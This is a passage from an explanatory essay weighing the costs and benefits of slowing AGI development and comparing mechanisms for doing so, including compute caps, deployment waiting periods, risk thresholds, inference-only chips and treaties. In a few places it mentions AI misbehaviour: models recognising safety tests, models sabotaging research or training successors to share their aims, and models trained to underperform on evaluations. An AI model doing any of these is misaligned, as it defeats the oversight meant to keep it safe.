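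A slowdown also need not use up the whole lead. If the gap is six months or more, American companies could spend two or three months on testing and still be ahead, unless AI research speeds up so much that two months become decisive. If "every month counts," as Sacks says, a month of safety work might matter as much as a month of lead.

### How has China responded?

The Chinese government criticised the American calls for a slower pace in September, describing them as "fearmongering" from a "Cold War playbook", according to TechRadar. Guo Jiakun, a Foreign Ministry spokesman, said that fearmongering, confrontation and malicious competition would disrupt the global governance of AI and serve nobody's interests. But Beijing was responding to an essay in which Amodei presented a Chinese lead as a grave danger, so its reply is weak evidence of how it would respond to an offer that treated both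 sides equally.

China's past policy does not make the answer much clearer. In *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads*, Singer and Sheehan (2025) find that Chinese leaders have alternated between promoting AI and controlling it since 2017, loosening rules to help companies catch up when they feel technologically weak and tightening them when they feel strong. If that pattern holds, the chip restrictions might make Beijing less willing to slow down, while an American pause that let China draw level might make it more willing to impose rules. But the controls Singer and Sheehan describe are largely ideological, and a government can censor a chatbot without slowing AI research. They also find that the pattern had become less reliable by 2025, because the leaders had grown confident about AI while the economy was weak.

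Grace adds that, if the argument from rivalry is right and only fear of China keeps the United States from slowing down, China could propose that both slow down and expect a serious answer. She thinks Americans tend to overlook this opportunity for China. For a survey of machine learning researchers, Grace wrote to about a thousand in Asia and found that the hundred or so who replied were much like their American colleagues. This is weak evidence about the Chinese government, but it suggests that people in China could also understand the danger and argue for caution.

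## Is the safety gained by delay worth what delay costs?

If governments and companies could slow AGI research without letting a rival take the lead, the case for doing so would depend on how much safer a delay would make AGI and what people would lose by waiting.

### What extra time could buy

Some safety work takes time no matter how much money goes into it. Researchers have to see the results of one experiment before they can design the next, and a flaw that appears only after a system has run for a year takes a year to find. Institutions are often even slower. A legislature may need years to pass a law, and an agency then has to hire inspectors and write standards.

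*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) compares the time between important changes in deployed AI with the time people need to assess each change and respond. If major new capabilities arrive every four months and each takes nine months to guard against, two more will have arrived before the response to the first is ready. The paper notes that this does not prove safeguards are falling further behind, because existing restrictions may already cover a new capability or the developer may hold it back. The gap widens only if capabilities grow faster than people's ability to control them.

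Developers also learn from accidents, provided they stop for long enough to find the cause. The British airline BOAC grounded its Comet jets after one broke up in January 1954. It made dozens of modifications and resumed flights in March without knowing why the jet had broken up, and a second Comet broke up in April. Engineers tested a whole fuselage in a water tank only after the second crash, and found that metal fatigue could tear the cabin open. An AI developer could make the same mistake by fixing the visible symptoms of an incident and carrying on.

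Waiting is most valuable when nobody can reverse a mistake. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) distinguishes learning by doing, as people build and use more of a technology, from learning by waiting, as time reveals the effects of what they have already built. Learning by doing is risky if people cannot undo what they build. Going slower to learn by waiting delays the benefits but keeps open the option of stopping later.

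The two economists then consider a company that gains more than society does if the technology turns out well, or suffers less if it turns out badly. They prove that a regulator gets the best guarantee against the worst case by capping how fast the company may scale up and adjusting the cap as evidence comes in. The regulator would also have no reason to abandon this policy later. But the proof covers only a company with no rivals, and it does not show how low the cap should be, which could be very high if the technology looked safe enough.

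### Speeding up protection

Differential technological development means speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones. For example, a government might fund better vaccines and virus detection before it funds research that makes viruses easier to design. With AI, it could slow capability research, speed up safety research, or do both.

*How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) considers delaying advanced AI, nanotechnology and synthetic biology together while investing in safety research, which would take a great deal of coordination. Even if people could delay only AI, the paper argues that one more year without advanced AI might reduce the total risk, because AI is probably the most dangerous of these technologies. It does not support waiting for centuries, because safety researchers would probably make the easiest discoveries first, so each further year would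 help less. Eventually, a year of delay would add more danger from some other technology than safety research removed from AI.

*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) gives an argument for faster science in general. Large organisations such as governments usually get new capabilities some years before small groups, including terrorists. If that lag is *T* years and capabilities grow at a yearly rate of *g*, the lag multiplies the ratio of defensive to offensive capabilities by (1 + *g*)^*T*. With a lag of 20 years, this factor is about 1.8 if capabilities grow by 3% a year, but about 1.2 if they grow by 1%. The slower growth therefore reduces the defenders' relative strength by about a third.

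The advantage shrinks if AI gives small groups early access to new capabilities, and it disappears if AI eliminates the lag. The argument also concerns only attacks by small groups, so it gives little reason to hurry towards a system that even the largest organisations might be unable to control.

### Does safety research need the newest models?

Delay helps less if safety researchers need the models that a slowdown would prevent. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, expects a "safety windfall" once AGI exists, because researchers could then probe the real system, run it under controlled conditions and use it to help with their work. Until then, they have to study weaker systems and guess which methods will carry over to AGI.

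There is some support for this. Researchers could hardly have learned how often OpenAI's Astra recognises safety tests without studying it. But the size of the windfall is an assumption, and Bostrom chose the rates in his model to illustrate the idea. In one version, the risk falls at a yearly rate of 70% for the first four months or so after AGI arrives, 25% for the next year and 5% for the five years after that. Lifland is sceptical of AI companies' "nebulous plans" to use AI to speed up safety research, and does not think anyone is within a year or two of knowing how to make superintelligence safe, even with such help.

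The need for new models is also a better argument for a well-timed pause than for constant speed. Companies replace their best models every few months, often before researchers have understood the last one. A pause would give researchers much longer to study the newest model. They could not find problems that appear only in more capable systems, so their progress would probably slow after a while. Nobody has measured how much they could still learn from today's models.

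### What people would lose

According to Bostrom, about 170,000 people die every day. He expects superintelligence to find cures for all diseases and to reverse ageing. Amodei, who trained as a biologist, went into AI because he thought it would eventually do more than anything else to speed up medical research. He also expects it to reduce poverty.

A delay would not forfeit all of this. Medical researchers could keep using today's models during most of the proposed slowdowns. Many people in poor countries die of diseases that doctors already know how to treat, so a new cure would not help them unless somebody paid to deliver it. Bostrom himself notes that new treatments need long clinical trials and more time to reach the whole world. But if AGI would eventually lead to those treatments, delaying it by a year would probably delay them by about a year too.

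AGI might also prevent other disasters. Bostrom suggests that it could help governments avoid wars and defend against engineered diseases. Stagnation also has dangers. Bostrom summarises a 2020 paper in which Leopold Aschenbrenner argues that humanity may be advanced enough to build doomsday weapons but not yet rich enough to spend heavily on protection. Faster growth could shorten that period, even if it added to the risk in the near term. A pause meant to be short could also become permanent, and humanity would then never get the benefits of AGI.

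### How much safer would a year's delay have to make us?

Suppose that AGI, if it went well, would prevent every death from the day it arrived. A year's delay would then mean about 60 million more deaths. In a world of about 8 billion people, the delay would prevent as many deaths as it caused if it cut the risk of human extinction by 60 million divided by 8 billion, or 0.75 percentage points. A five-year delay would have to cut the risk by 3.75 points, and a two-month delay by about 0.13 points.

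Whether a delay could save more lives than it loses depends on how high the risk from AGI is and how quickly research reduces it. If AGI had a 20% chance of killing everyone, and a year's delay gave researchers time to cut that risk by a tenth, the risk would fall by two percentage points, and the delay would easily save more lives than it lost. If the chance were only 2%, the same research would lower it by just 0.2 points, and the delay would lose more lives than it saved.

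The break-even point moves a good deal with the assumptions:

| Assumption | Cost of a year's delay | Cost of extinction | Break-even cut in risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI would prevent every death | 60 million lives | 8 billion lives | 0.75 points |
| AGI would prevent a tenth of deaths | 6 million lives | 8 billion lives | 0.075 points |
| Each person saved would gain ten years | 600 million life-years | 320 billion life-years | 0.19 points |
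| Everyone would live another 1,400 years | 84 billion life-years | 11.2 trillion life-years | 0.75 points |
| 100 billion future people count too | 60 million lives | 108 billion lives | 0.06 points |

The third row assumes that extinction would take 40 years of life from the average person. Counting life-years makes delay look better, because the people who die in a given year are mostly old and would gain fewer years from AGI than others would lose to extinction. But if AGI could keep everyone alive for another 1,400 years, someone who died just before it arrived would lose as much as anyone else, so the break-even point returns to 0.75.

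All these figures depend on the assumption that AGI would go well if it did not cause extinction. If AGI had a 20% chance of killing everyone, the expected number of lives lost to a year's delay would be 48 million instead of 60 million, and the break-even point in the first row would fall to 0.6 points. The calculation also leaves out ways a pause could backfire, such as by letting unused chips pile up.

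### When future generations count

One hundred billion future people is a very low estimate if humanity can spread beyond Earth. In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) considers the Virgo Supercluster, a group of galaxies that includes our own and has about 10^13 stars. If 10 billion people could live around each star, 10^23 people could live there at once. If each person lived for a century, or about 3 billion seconds, every second of delay in settling the supercluster would lose more than 10 trillion potential lives. His larger estimate, which assumes that computers could run human minds, is about 10^29 lives a second.

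Bostrom concludes that safety matters much more than speed, even though the loss from delay looks like an overwhelming argument for speed. His reason is that a delay loses only a small part of the future, all of which would be lost in an extinction. If humanity's future would last a billion years, a 1% chance of losing it is as bad, on average, as losing 10 million years of it. Galaxies last for billions of years, so Bostrom thinks that cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years. By that standard, a year's delay would have to cut the risk by only a ten-millionth of a percentage point. *Astronomical Waste*, an Effective Altruism Forum entry on the idea, notes that writers now often use the phrase for the loss from extinction, although Bostrom coined it for the loss from delay.

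Delaying AI for the sake of safety might raise the total risk of extinction if it left people exposed to an engineered plague that AI could have stopped. In Binder's *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* (2021), as Bostrom describes it, the best time to launch AGI is when the gain from further safety work no longer exceeds the background risk from everything else. If other dangers had a 0.1% chance of ending civilisation each year, waiting would be worthwhile as long as each year cut the risk from AI by more than about 0.1 percentage points. That could still justify decades of delay, but probably not thousands of years.

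The case for putting safety so far ahead of speed also assumes that possible people count about as much as actual people. Someone who thinks nobody is harmed if a happy person never exists can reject that assumption, and would then have to weigh the lives of people alive now.

### When only people now alive count

Bostrom noted in 2003 that someone who cares only about existing people has to weigh the risk that those people die in a catastrophe against the risk that they die of old age before better technology arrives. His 2026 paper, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, works through that tradeoff. In the LessWrong discussion of the paper, he said he would not defend caring only about existing people as the correct moral view overall, but thinks it could be part of a more plausible one.

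Bostrom compares building AGI to risky surgery for someone who will otherwise die of heart disease, and rejects the comparison to Russian roulette. He assumes that the average person has 40 years left. With AGI, everyone might keep the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old and live about 1,400 more years on average. If *x* is the chance that superintelligence kills everyone, launching it immediately raises life expectancy whenever (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is greater than 40, which is true for any risk below about 97%. If AGI would add only 20 years to people's lives, the limit is 33%.

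These limits compare launching at once with never launching. But a heart patient can also wait for a better surgeon, so Bostrom next supposes that safety research cuts the risk by a fixed percentage each year. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives the best waiting times under these assumptions:

| Yearly cut in risk | Starting risk 5% | Starting risk 20% | Starting risk 50% | Starting risk 80% |
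|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | No wait | No wait | No wait | 14.3 years |
| 10% | No wait | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

Long waits make sense in this model only if the risk starts high and falls fairly slowly. If it falls very fast, a short wait is enough, and if it hardly falls, waiting achieves little.

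To derive the rule behind the table, let *p* be the current risk, *r* the rate at which research reduces it, *m* the yearly death rate before AGI and *n* the death rate after it. Waiting reduces the risk by *rp* a year, but a fraction *m* of people die in that year, each of whom had a 1 − *p* chance of surviving the launch. After a small correction for the ordinary life people enjoy while they wait, the best time to launch is when *rp* = *m*(1 − *p*) − *n*, which is when *p* has fallen to (*m* − *n*)/(*m* + *r*).

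If research cuts the risk by 10% a year (*r* is about 0.105), then under Bostrom's figures and assumptions it would be best to launch superintelligence while it still had about a 19% chance of killing everyone.

That result depends heavily on the death rate. Bostrom converts 40 years of remaining life into a constant death rate of one in 40, or 2.5% a year, which would mean about 200 million deaths in the first year among 8 billion people. His own figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to only 62 million a year. The actual number is lower because most people alive today are fairly young and will die decades from now. The constant rate makes a short delay look more than three times as deadly as it would be.

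With a death rate of 0.75% in the same formula, the best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to about 6%. If the risk started at 20% and fell by 10% a year, the best wait would be about 11 years instead of eight months. The wait would be somewhat shorter in practice, because people alive today will die at a higher rate as they age. But if the risk started at 5%, launching immediately would still be best.

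Bostrom's answers also vary a lot with how people value the future. Suppose the risk starts at 50% and falls by 1% a year. If people value each year of life 3% less for every year they have to wait for it, the best delay rises from zero to 29 years. If life after AGI would also be twice as good, the best delay falls back to zero. It then rises to about four years if people are also moderately reluctant to gamble with their lives.

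In a more detailed version that includes the safety windfall and these other adjustments, a starting risk of 20% justifies a pause of about 16 months once AGI exists. If developers could also choose when to reach AGI, they would often do best to reach it sooner and then pause. Bostrom sums this up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". But this advice depends on the windfall and on developers being able to keep a finished AGI safely in the laboratory for a year or more. If they might lose control of it there, a pause before release would come too late.

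Safety tests would let developers decide when to launch as evidence came in, instead of choosing a date in advance. In one of Bostrom's scenarios, testing shortens the average wait from 6.3 years to 4.2, because good results make further delay unnecessary. In another, testing doubles the average wait to three years and cuts the average risk at launch from 15.1% to 11.5%. Tests are useful only if the people in charge will delay when the results are bad.

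Better medicine would make waiting less harmful. Bostrom imagines people becoming confident that the rate of ageing would fall by 90% within five years, even without AGI. A 50-year delay would then do them less harm than a ten-year delay would at today's death rates. One LessWrong commenter called this the most reasonable alternative to rushing and complained that Bostrom treats it as a side case. In the same discussion, Bostrom accepted that progress in longevity medicine would justify longer delays, but said it had been slow so far. He also thought AI might help before it reached full AGI, and that this would be a good example of differential technological development.

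### How small can careful builders make the risk?

Amodei believes people can make the risks of AI very small "with the right choices", such as training models carefully, learning to see what happens inside them, and holding them back when something looks wrong. Lifland thinks this would take many years of slowdown, because nobody yet knows with high confidence how to make superintelligent AI safe.

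The two views imply very different delays. If careful building had already reduced the risk of extinction to 0.5%, even removing it completely would not justify a year's delay, at least if only present lives counted, because the break-even is 0.75 points. If the risk were 20% and falling by a tenth each year, several years of delay would be worthwhile. Someone who thought the two cases equally likely should treat the risk as about 10%. A year's delay would then reduce it by about one percentage point, which is still above the break-even.

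Neither view has much direct evidence, because nobody has built the systems they concern. The good behaviour of today's models is weak evidence about systems that could resist correction. Researchers have not yet found a reliable method, but this does not mean that they will need many years. But Amodei makes the stronger claim, since he expects developers to succeed at something they have never done. His promise to stop if he came to think otherwise is reassuring only if the warning signs would appear in time.

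Amodei and Lifland disagree less about the next step. Lifland supports Amodei's proposal that developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model in AI research, though he wants a longer wait. His group's median estimate is that applying the rule to every model improvement from January 2027 would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. Even if the rule delayed every benefit of AGI by five months, it would have to cut the risk of extinction by only about 0.3 percentage points to justify the delay. That seems easy to achieve if the risk is anywhere near 10%, but not if Amodei is right that careful builders can make it very small.

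### Who bears the risk, and who decides?

In the LessWrong discussion, Jan Kulveit objects that Bostrom's surgery analogy ignores the patient's preferences and lets a planner decide when to operate. A surgeon may not operate on a competent patient who refuses, even if the operation would probably lengthen her life. People may want their children to have happy lives, the world to continue, or to live in a world they understand. Bostrom replies that he is deliberately studying one part of ethics at a time. He adds that concern for children favours waiting, but concern for elderly parents favours speed.

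The surgery analogy also involves only one patient, whereas AGI would affect 8 billion people with differing interests, none of whom could opt out. By Bostrom's reasoning, people who are old, sick or poor should generally prefer an earlier launch, because they have less to lose and less time to wait, while young and healthy people can wait longer. If society gives extra weight to the worst off, as it should under many ethical theories, this favours an earlier launch.

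But poor people would gain only if the benefits reached them. Some of Bostrom's critics fear that powerful people would align AGI with themselves and rule everyone else permanently, which for many might be worse than death. His main calculations do not include this outcome. People's views also do not always follow from their age. In *Full Speed Ahead*, the mathematician Olle Häggström, who is 58, calls the case for accelerating AI "abhorrent" in present circumstances and fears that AI will kill him before he reaches 65.

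Averages can also hide great unfairness, so a good average cannot settle whether delay is worthwhile. Bostrom notes that his figure for the risk of extinction could instead stand for the expected share of people who die. A launch certain to kill 96% of people and give the other 4% another 1,400 years would then raise average life expectancy from 40 years to 56, but hardly anyone would call it fair. Bostrom intends the simple model only as a calculation of life expectancy, and he discusses risk aversion and fairness later in the paper.

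Who makes the decision also matters. Binder found that accepting a risk of a few percent could be rational for humanity, but that selfish people should accept more. Company founders might gain fame and enormous wealth from AGI, and if it killed all 8 billion people, each founder would personally lose only one life. This is a good reason not to leave the timing to them, even if they are honest about the dangers.

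Patients who might die waiting for a cure have not agreed to a slowdown either. Exposing people to a new danger does need more justification than failing to provide a benefit, but a government that banned AGI would be stopping other people from providing the benefit, which also needs a strong justification. In either case, a public decision would be fairer than a private one, although it could not obtain everyone's consent, because children cannot vote and citizens of other countries cannot vote in American elections.

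### Which ethical concerns would time ease?

A delay would help most with the risk of losing control of AI, if researchers used it to learn how to test and control more capable systems. It could also help with misuse, because software companies would have more time to fix the security flaws that the next models might find.

Delay would give workers more time to retrain and governments more time to prepare better support for people who lost their jobs. But retraining helps only if there is still work that people can do better or more cheaply than machines. If AGI eventually did nearly everything, people would need another source of income whether it arrived in 2030 or 2050.

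A delay would not by itself stop a few people from gaining too much power. Legislators could use the time to write laws on who controls AGI and who receives the profits, but the leading companies could also use it to strengthen their position. A delay would also give the public a chance to decide, but the objection that they never consented to AGI would be just as strong after ten years in which nobody asked them.

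Philosophers might never agree on whether AI systems can have experiences, however long the delay. If such systems could suffer, a delay would still prevent some harm, because developers would create fewer of them while the question remained open.

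## How could a slowdown be carried out, and could it backfire?

Amodei and Lifland both want developers to wait before using a new model to develop its successor. Other proposals would limit the chips a company may use for research, stop research at a set level of capability, or change which chips factories may make. Each of these rules requires someone to check compliance, and each leaves a determined developer some way around it.

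### Waiting before a model helps build the next

Amodei proposes a period of 60 to 90 days in which researchers could test a much more capable new model but would keep using older ones for their work. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests a stricter version, in which AI research could use only models that finished training at least nine months earlier.

Under the stricter rule, the public would probably get each model before the company used it for research, the reverse of the present order. The rule would also delay when a model could first sabotage research or train its successor to share its aims. The rule has the most effect if AI greatly speeds up research, so a company that doubts this would give up little by accepting it.

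To enforce a waiting period, auditors inside the company would review what its models had done and decide what counted as AI research. Exemptions for testing and safety work would be useful, but a developer could use them to disguise prohibited research. A developer might also split one large advance into many small ones, so that no model was "significantly" more capable than the last.

The simplest way for a company to cheat on a limit on AI research is to run a new model on chips the auditors don't know about. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, argues that almost every such limit has this weakness. Enforcing even a rule that never mentions chips therefore requires a reliable account of what the company's chips are doing.

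Lifland and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project have estimated how much time such waits would gain:

| Waiting period | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

These are medians from a forecasting model, with wide ranges around them. The first row assumes that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model, which Lifland calls generous. The second assumes that Anthropic's experimental 14-day wait stays in force the whole time AI is taking over AI research. The wait probably delays the later milestone more because AI would be doing most of the research by then, so holding back the newest model would slow the work more.

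According to the same forecasting model, postponing a pretraining run by six weeks, as Anthropic has done, delays dangerous capabilities by only two or three days. Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low. The delay can be this short because the company's other research continues. Amodei also expects that research to make up some of the lost time, but "by no means all of it", in UA.News's paraphrase. Amodei and the forecast could both be right, since the next flagship model might arrive weeks late while the research behind later models is hardly delayed.

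The group that made these estimates wants a much stronger slowdown, and low figures for mild measures help its case. Nobody can yet check the estimates against events, so they are best read as a ranking of the measures.

### Capping the compute that goes into research

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes capping the share of a company's compute that may go to capability research. The company would first disclose how it uses its chips and then have to bring research below the cap. In the paper's example, 64% of the compute initially goes to capability research and 19% to serving customers. With a cap of about 20%, the share for customers rises to 51%, and safety work also gets more. Because companies could keep earning money from their chips, a cap would cost them much less than switching the chips off.

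For each job, the company records the chip-hours, the type of chip, the user, the model and the data, and an independent auditor verifies the disclosure. In the longer version on the proposal's website, Dean and Larsen (2026) concede that this basic method is not robust enough to verify a slowdown, which would give companies a strong reason to cheat. They think extra measures could limit the error to about 6%. If that means six percentage points, a company with a 15% cap could be using 21%, two-fifths more than it should.

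A company could also outsource the forbidden work. It might sell access to its model to a friendly firm, which would use it to generate training data and sell that back. The AI Futures Project would therefore ban companies from buying AI-generated data or training on their customers' data. To stop companies from passing off capability research as safety research, it would also make them publish the results and most of the code from a set share of their safety compute. Competitors could then use any capability research done with that share.

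Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay the "intelligence explosion", a period of very rapid progress driven by AI research on AI, by a year. They do not think a year would be enough to prevent an AI takeover, and would use the time to set up something more durable.

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) uses a different model to forecast the length of task that AI systems can complete. In this model, halving the growth rate of compute also halves the growth rate of task length. A length that had been doubling every four months, for example, would double every eight. The result assumes that better algorithms come from experiments, which need compute. The paper calls this assumption contestable because it rules out runaway progress through software alone. If AI researchers could find better algorithms with very few experiments, a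 compute cap would slow progress much less.

Caps can also be adjustable. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* proposes a hard limit on research compute, a progressive tax on compute below that limit, and a cap on the size of individual training runs as a backstop. It favors controls that a government can tighten or loosen, because nobody can tell in advance when a complete pause would do the most good.

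A fixed percentage cap on AI R&D compute causes most of its delay early, while models are still fairly weak. The AI Futures Project would prefer the delay to come later, when the risk is higher and models are more useful for safety research. A waiting period before deployment fits this preference better because it slows progress more at higher levels of capability. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (2026), Lifland and a colleague, posting as elifland and romeo, still rate caps as similar or slightly better overall, and would ideally combine the two.

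### Stopping at a threshold

Amodei also wants the government to be able to block a model's release, its use inside the company that built it, or a frontier training run if the risk to the public is unacceptable. This power would restrain nobody until there was evidence of danger, and a company could go faster by making its models safer. The difficulty is deciding what counts as too dangerous.

The AI Futures Project describes how this might work. Several independent assessors, each with an employee's access to a company, would estimate the chance that the company's work over some coming period leads to an irreversible AI takeover. The government would average their estimates and might require each company to stay below 1% a month. By comparison, American aviation rules allow a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour. Three companies that each ran a 1% risk every month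 for 18 months would together have about a 42% chance of causing a takeover (1 − 0.99^54). The group does not consider this safe. In its hypothetical example, going at full speed would carry a 75% risk, and about 40% is the best the United States could do alone while staying ahead of China.

A developer could train a model to do badly on the tests that would trigger the limit. Auditors might catch this by training the model on the same kind of task and checking whether its performance suddenly recovers. Written risk reports are easier to manipulate. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, doubts that anyone could specify a report that would be hard for a determined company to game. He says that Anthropic already wrote one safety framework to satisfy a California law and keeps another that it actually uses. He also thinks evaluators now working inside AI companies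 have less access than the companies promised.

Judgements of risk also give officials a lot of discretion. A government could use them to punish a company it disliked, and nobody could prove that the assessor was biased. Lifland still supports letting the government block models, because the alternative is to trust companies to weigh public risks against their own profits.

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed a more mechanical threshold, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development*. Developers would agree on limits based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text. A perplexity of eight means the model is, on average, as uncertain as someone choosing among eight equally likely options, so a lower perplexity means better predictions. Companies would not cross a limit until researchers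 reached a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. Pachocki did not say what the first limit should be or when it should start.

A developer can measure perplexity during training, before the model has done anything dangerous. But perplexity depends on the test text, and it is a poor measure of the skills a model gains from reinforcement learning. These limits are presumably why Pachocki wants other measurements too.

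### Making chips that cannot train

In October 2026, more than two dozen researchers proposed what they called a "hardwired pause". It would stop the training of new frontier models for perhaps ten years by changing the chips themselves. Two of the authors, William Fithian and Wesley Holliday of the University of California, Berkeley, explained the plan in Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*. It has roughly four steps:

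1. Governments find and register nearly all existing AI chips.
2. Inspectors verify that nobody is using those chips to train frontier models.
3. Factories stop making chips that can train such models, and make "inference-only" chips that can run existing ones.
4. As the new chips become available, governments phase out the old ones.

Chips that can run AI models but not train them are technically plausible because running a model is simpler than training it. To answer a question, a chip passes data forwards through the model's weights. Training also requires working backwards to find how each weight contributed to the error, then changing the weights. A chip can leave out the operations that only training needs, or have one model's weights permanently built in.

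A startup called Taalas has already built a chip of the second kind for a small Meta model, according to *Hardwired*, an article on AI Central. Taalas claimed that the chip produced text 74 times as fast as a leading Nvidia chip, though nobody had published independent tests. Such chips have had little appeal so far because developers replace their models so often. A pause would remove that problem, as an article in Mint on the hardwired pause points out.

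Cheating would require many hidden chips. Fithian estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra on more than 100,000 chips over four to six months, and says that all of China has less hardware than OpenAI. A cheater would have to use that many chips for months while pretending they were being used for something else. Inference-only chips might help a cheater a little, because an approved model running on them could write training data for a hidden cluster, but the cheater would still need chips that could train.

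Under the plan, programmers could still extend what people can do with AI by building better software around approved models or giving a model longer to work on each problem. *The Closing Window* classes a shift towards giving models more time as almost impossible to reverse. The plan needs both the United States and China to join. Holliday thinks the hardest part may be finding the political will, although a crippling cyberattack could quickly change that.

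### An international agreement

The most detailed treaty proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that thinks superintelligence built with present methods would probably kill everyone. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition that limits the total number of calculations used to train any model. Researchers count these calculations in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single arithmetic step.

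| Total training compute | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10^22 FLOP | No approval needed |
| 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Approval and monitoring |
| Above 10^24 FLOP | Prohibited |

The upper limit is strict. Training DeepSeek's R1, released in early 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, four times the limit. People could keep using existing models, but nobody could train another with that much compute.

No one would be allowed to keep more than the equivalent of 16 of Nvidia's powerful H100 chips outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. If each chip performed 4 × 10^14 useful operations (FLOP) a second, all 16 would reach 10^22 FLOP in about 18 days but would need about five years to reach 10^24. The limit would therefore allow small projects but make a forbidden one very slow.

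The agreement would also ban research that could lead to superintelligence or make the rules harder to verify. Only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for this research, so governments would check on them through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence work. Countries that broke the agreement or stayed outside it would face export controls and sanctions. If those failed, members could take stronger measures to disrupt the work, which might cause a serious international crisis. The restrictions would be lifted only when safety researchers had a record of success going back years, which the proposal acknowledges could take decades.

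"Plan A", from the AI Futures Project, proposes a shorter slowdown, which Axios' *First look* (2026) reports would delay superintelligence until 2040. According to Semafor's *View*, the United States and China would pause frontier research for a couple of years while they prepared for safer development. The plan would make all AI research public, so that neither side could benefit from a secret advance, and would modify existing chips so that they could run models but not train them. Semafor's columnist called it "pie-in-the-sky" because it needs political leaders to put aside their own interests.

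Scher and colleagues admit that neither government was worried enough in 2025 to accept their agreement. They propose to build up to it in stages, starting with transparency, as countries have often done in arms control.

### Finding and counting the chips

All these plans are easier to check because so few companies can make advanced chips. The chips require extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which only ASML makes, and ASML depends on a single German firm, Zeiss, for the mirrors. Each machine costs about $400 million, according to *AI breakout time*, so sales are easy to trace. Shipping one takes 20 trucks and three cargo planes. According to *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), only three companies make the fast memory these chips need, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all the most advanced processors. The paper considers a secret factory for frontier AI chips infeasible today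 because it would be too large and complex. In the worst case, governments could stop production altogether.

Chips that companies have already sold are much harder to track. Fithian points out that businesses usually declare expensive computers to the tax authorities to write off the cost. A government hiding chips would leave no such tax records, but it would still need a building and a lot of electricity. Scher and colleagues propose searching for hidden chips using sales records, power data, intelligence and surprise inspections. They would not rely on voluntary reports, because the United States and China would each assume that the other was hiding some chips.

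A country could also use a small hidden cluster together with a large legal one. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) describes how it might do forbidden research in secret, then apply the results in an approved training run on monitored chips. Inspectors could look for unfamiliar methods in the approved run, but would have to recognise them.

### When training needs fewer chips

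Better algorithms weaken every limit on compute. Scher and colleagues use a 2024 estimate that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a model that needs 10^24 FLOP today would need about 10^22 after a little over four years, and anyone could train it without approval. To keep up, the treaty would have to cut its 16-chip limit to about five chips after one year and to less than one within three years.

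Ten years at that rate would reduce the compute needed by a factor of about 59,000. A model that needs 100,000 chips today could then, in principle, be trained on two. Ten years is a long time to extrapolate the trend, and a pause would probably slow it by leaving researchers fewer chips for experiments. But the calculation shows why a ten-year pause cannot depend on the size of today's data centres. The hardwired pause proposal acknowledges that the length of the pause depends partly on how fast training becomes more efficient.

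Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of about seven, equivalent to nearly two years of ordinary progress. This is the main reason Scher and colleagues want to restrict research as well as chips, though they dislike doing so. The research ban would have to hold back ideas, which are much harder to monitor than hardware.

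### Would progress jump when the pause ended?

Even a pause that everyone obeyed might make the arrival of AGI more dangerous. The usual worry is overhang, a build-up of unused chips or ideas that allows a sudden jump in AI capabilities when the pause ends.

Suppose that every year the chips available for a training run double and algorithms become three times as efficient, so the effective size of the largest run grows sixfold. Suppose also that a government stops all new frontier training runs for three years, while chipmakers and researchers carry on as before. When the ban ends, a developer can go straight to a run with 8 times the chips and 27 times the efficiency, or 216 times the effective size of the last one. Without the pause, developers would have reached that size at the same time, but in three steps, with a year to study each.

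AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* says this would happen only if the limit ends suddenly or developers evade it, and if progress can catch up most of the way to where it would have been. In the example, a government could prevent the jump by letting the effective size of training runs grow no more than sixfold a year after the pause, and people would keep the three years they had gained. The government could also stop the chips from piling up, as the hardwired pause would.

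A compute cap is more exposed because research could rebound as soon as the cap ended. A company limited to using 15% of its chips for research could return to 64%, more than four times as much, because the chips serving its customers could also train models. The AI Futures Project calls such spare compute "dry tinder". It proposed "mutually assured compute destruction" for Plan A, so that if a deal collapsed, neither side would have a large stock of chips to race with.

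There is little historical evidence for such jumps. AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* searched several hundred graphs of technological progress for a trend that stopped and then jumped back to its old path, and found no clear example. This is only mildly reassuring, because governments have rarely held back a technology while its ingredients kept improving. Overhang is a good argument against a pause with a fixed end date and no plan for what follows, but a fairly weak one against slowing down gradually.

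### Would the work move to worse places?

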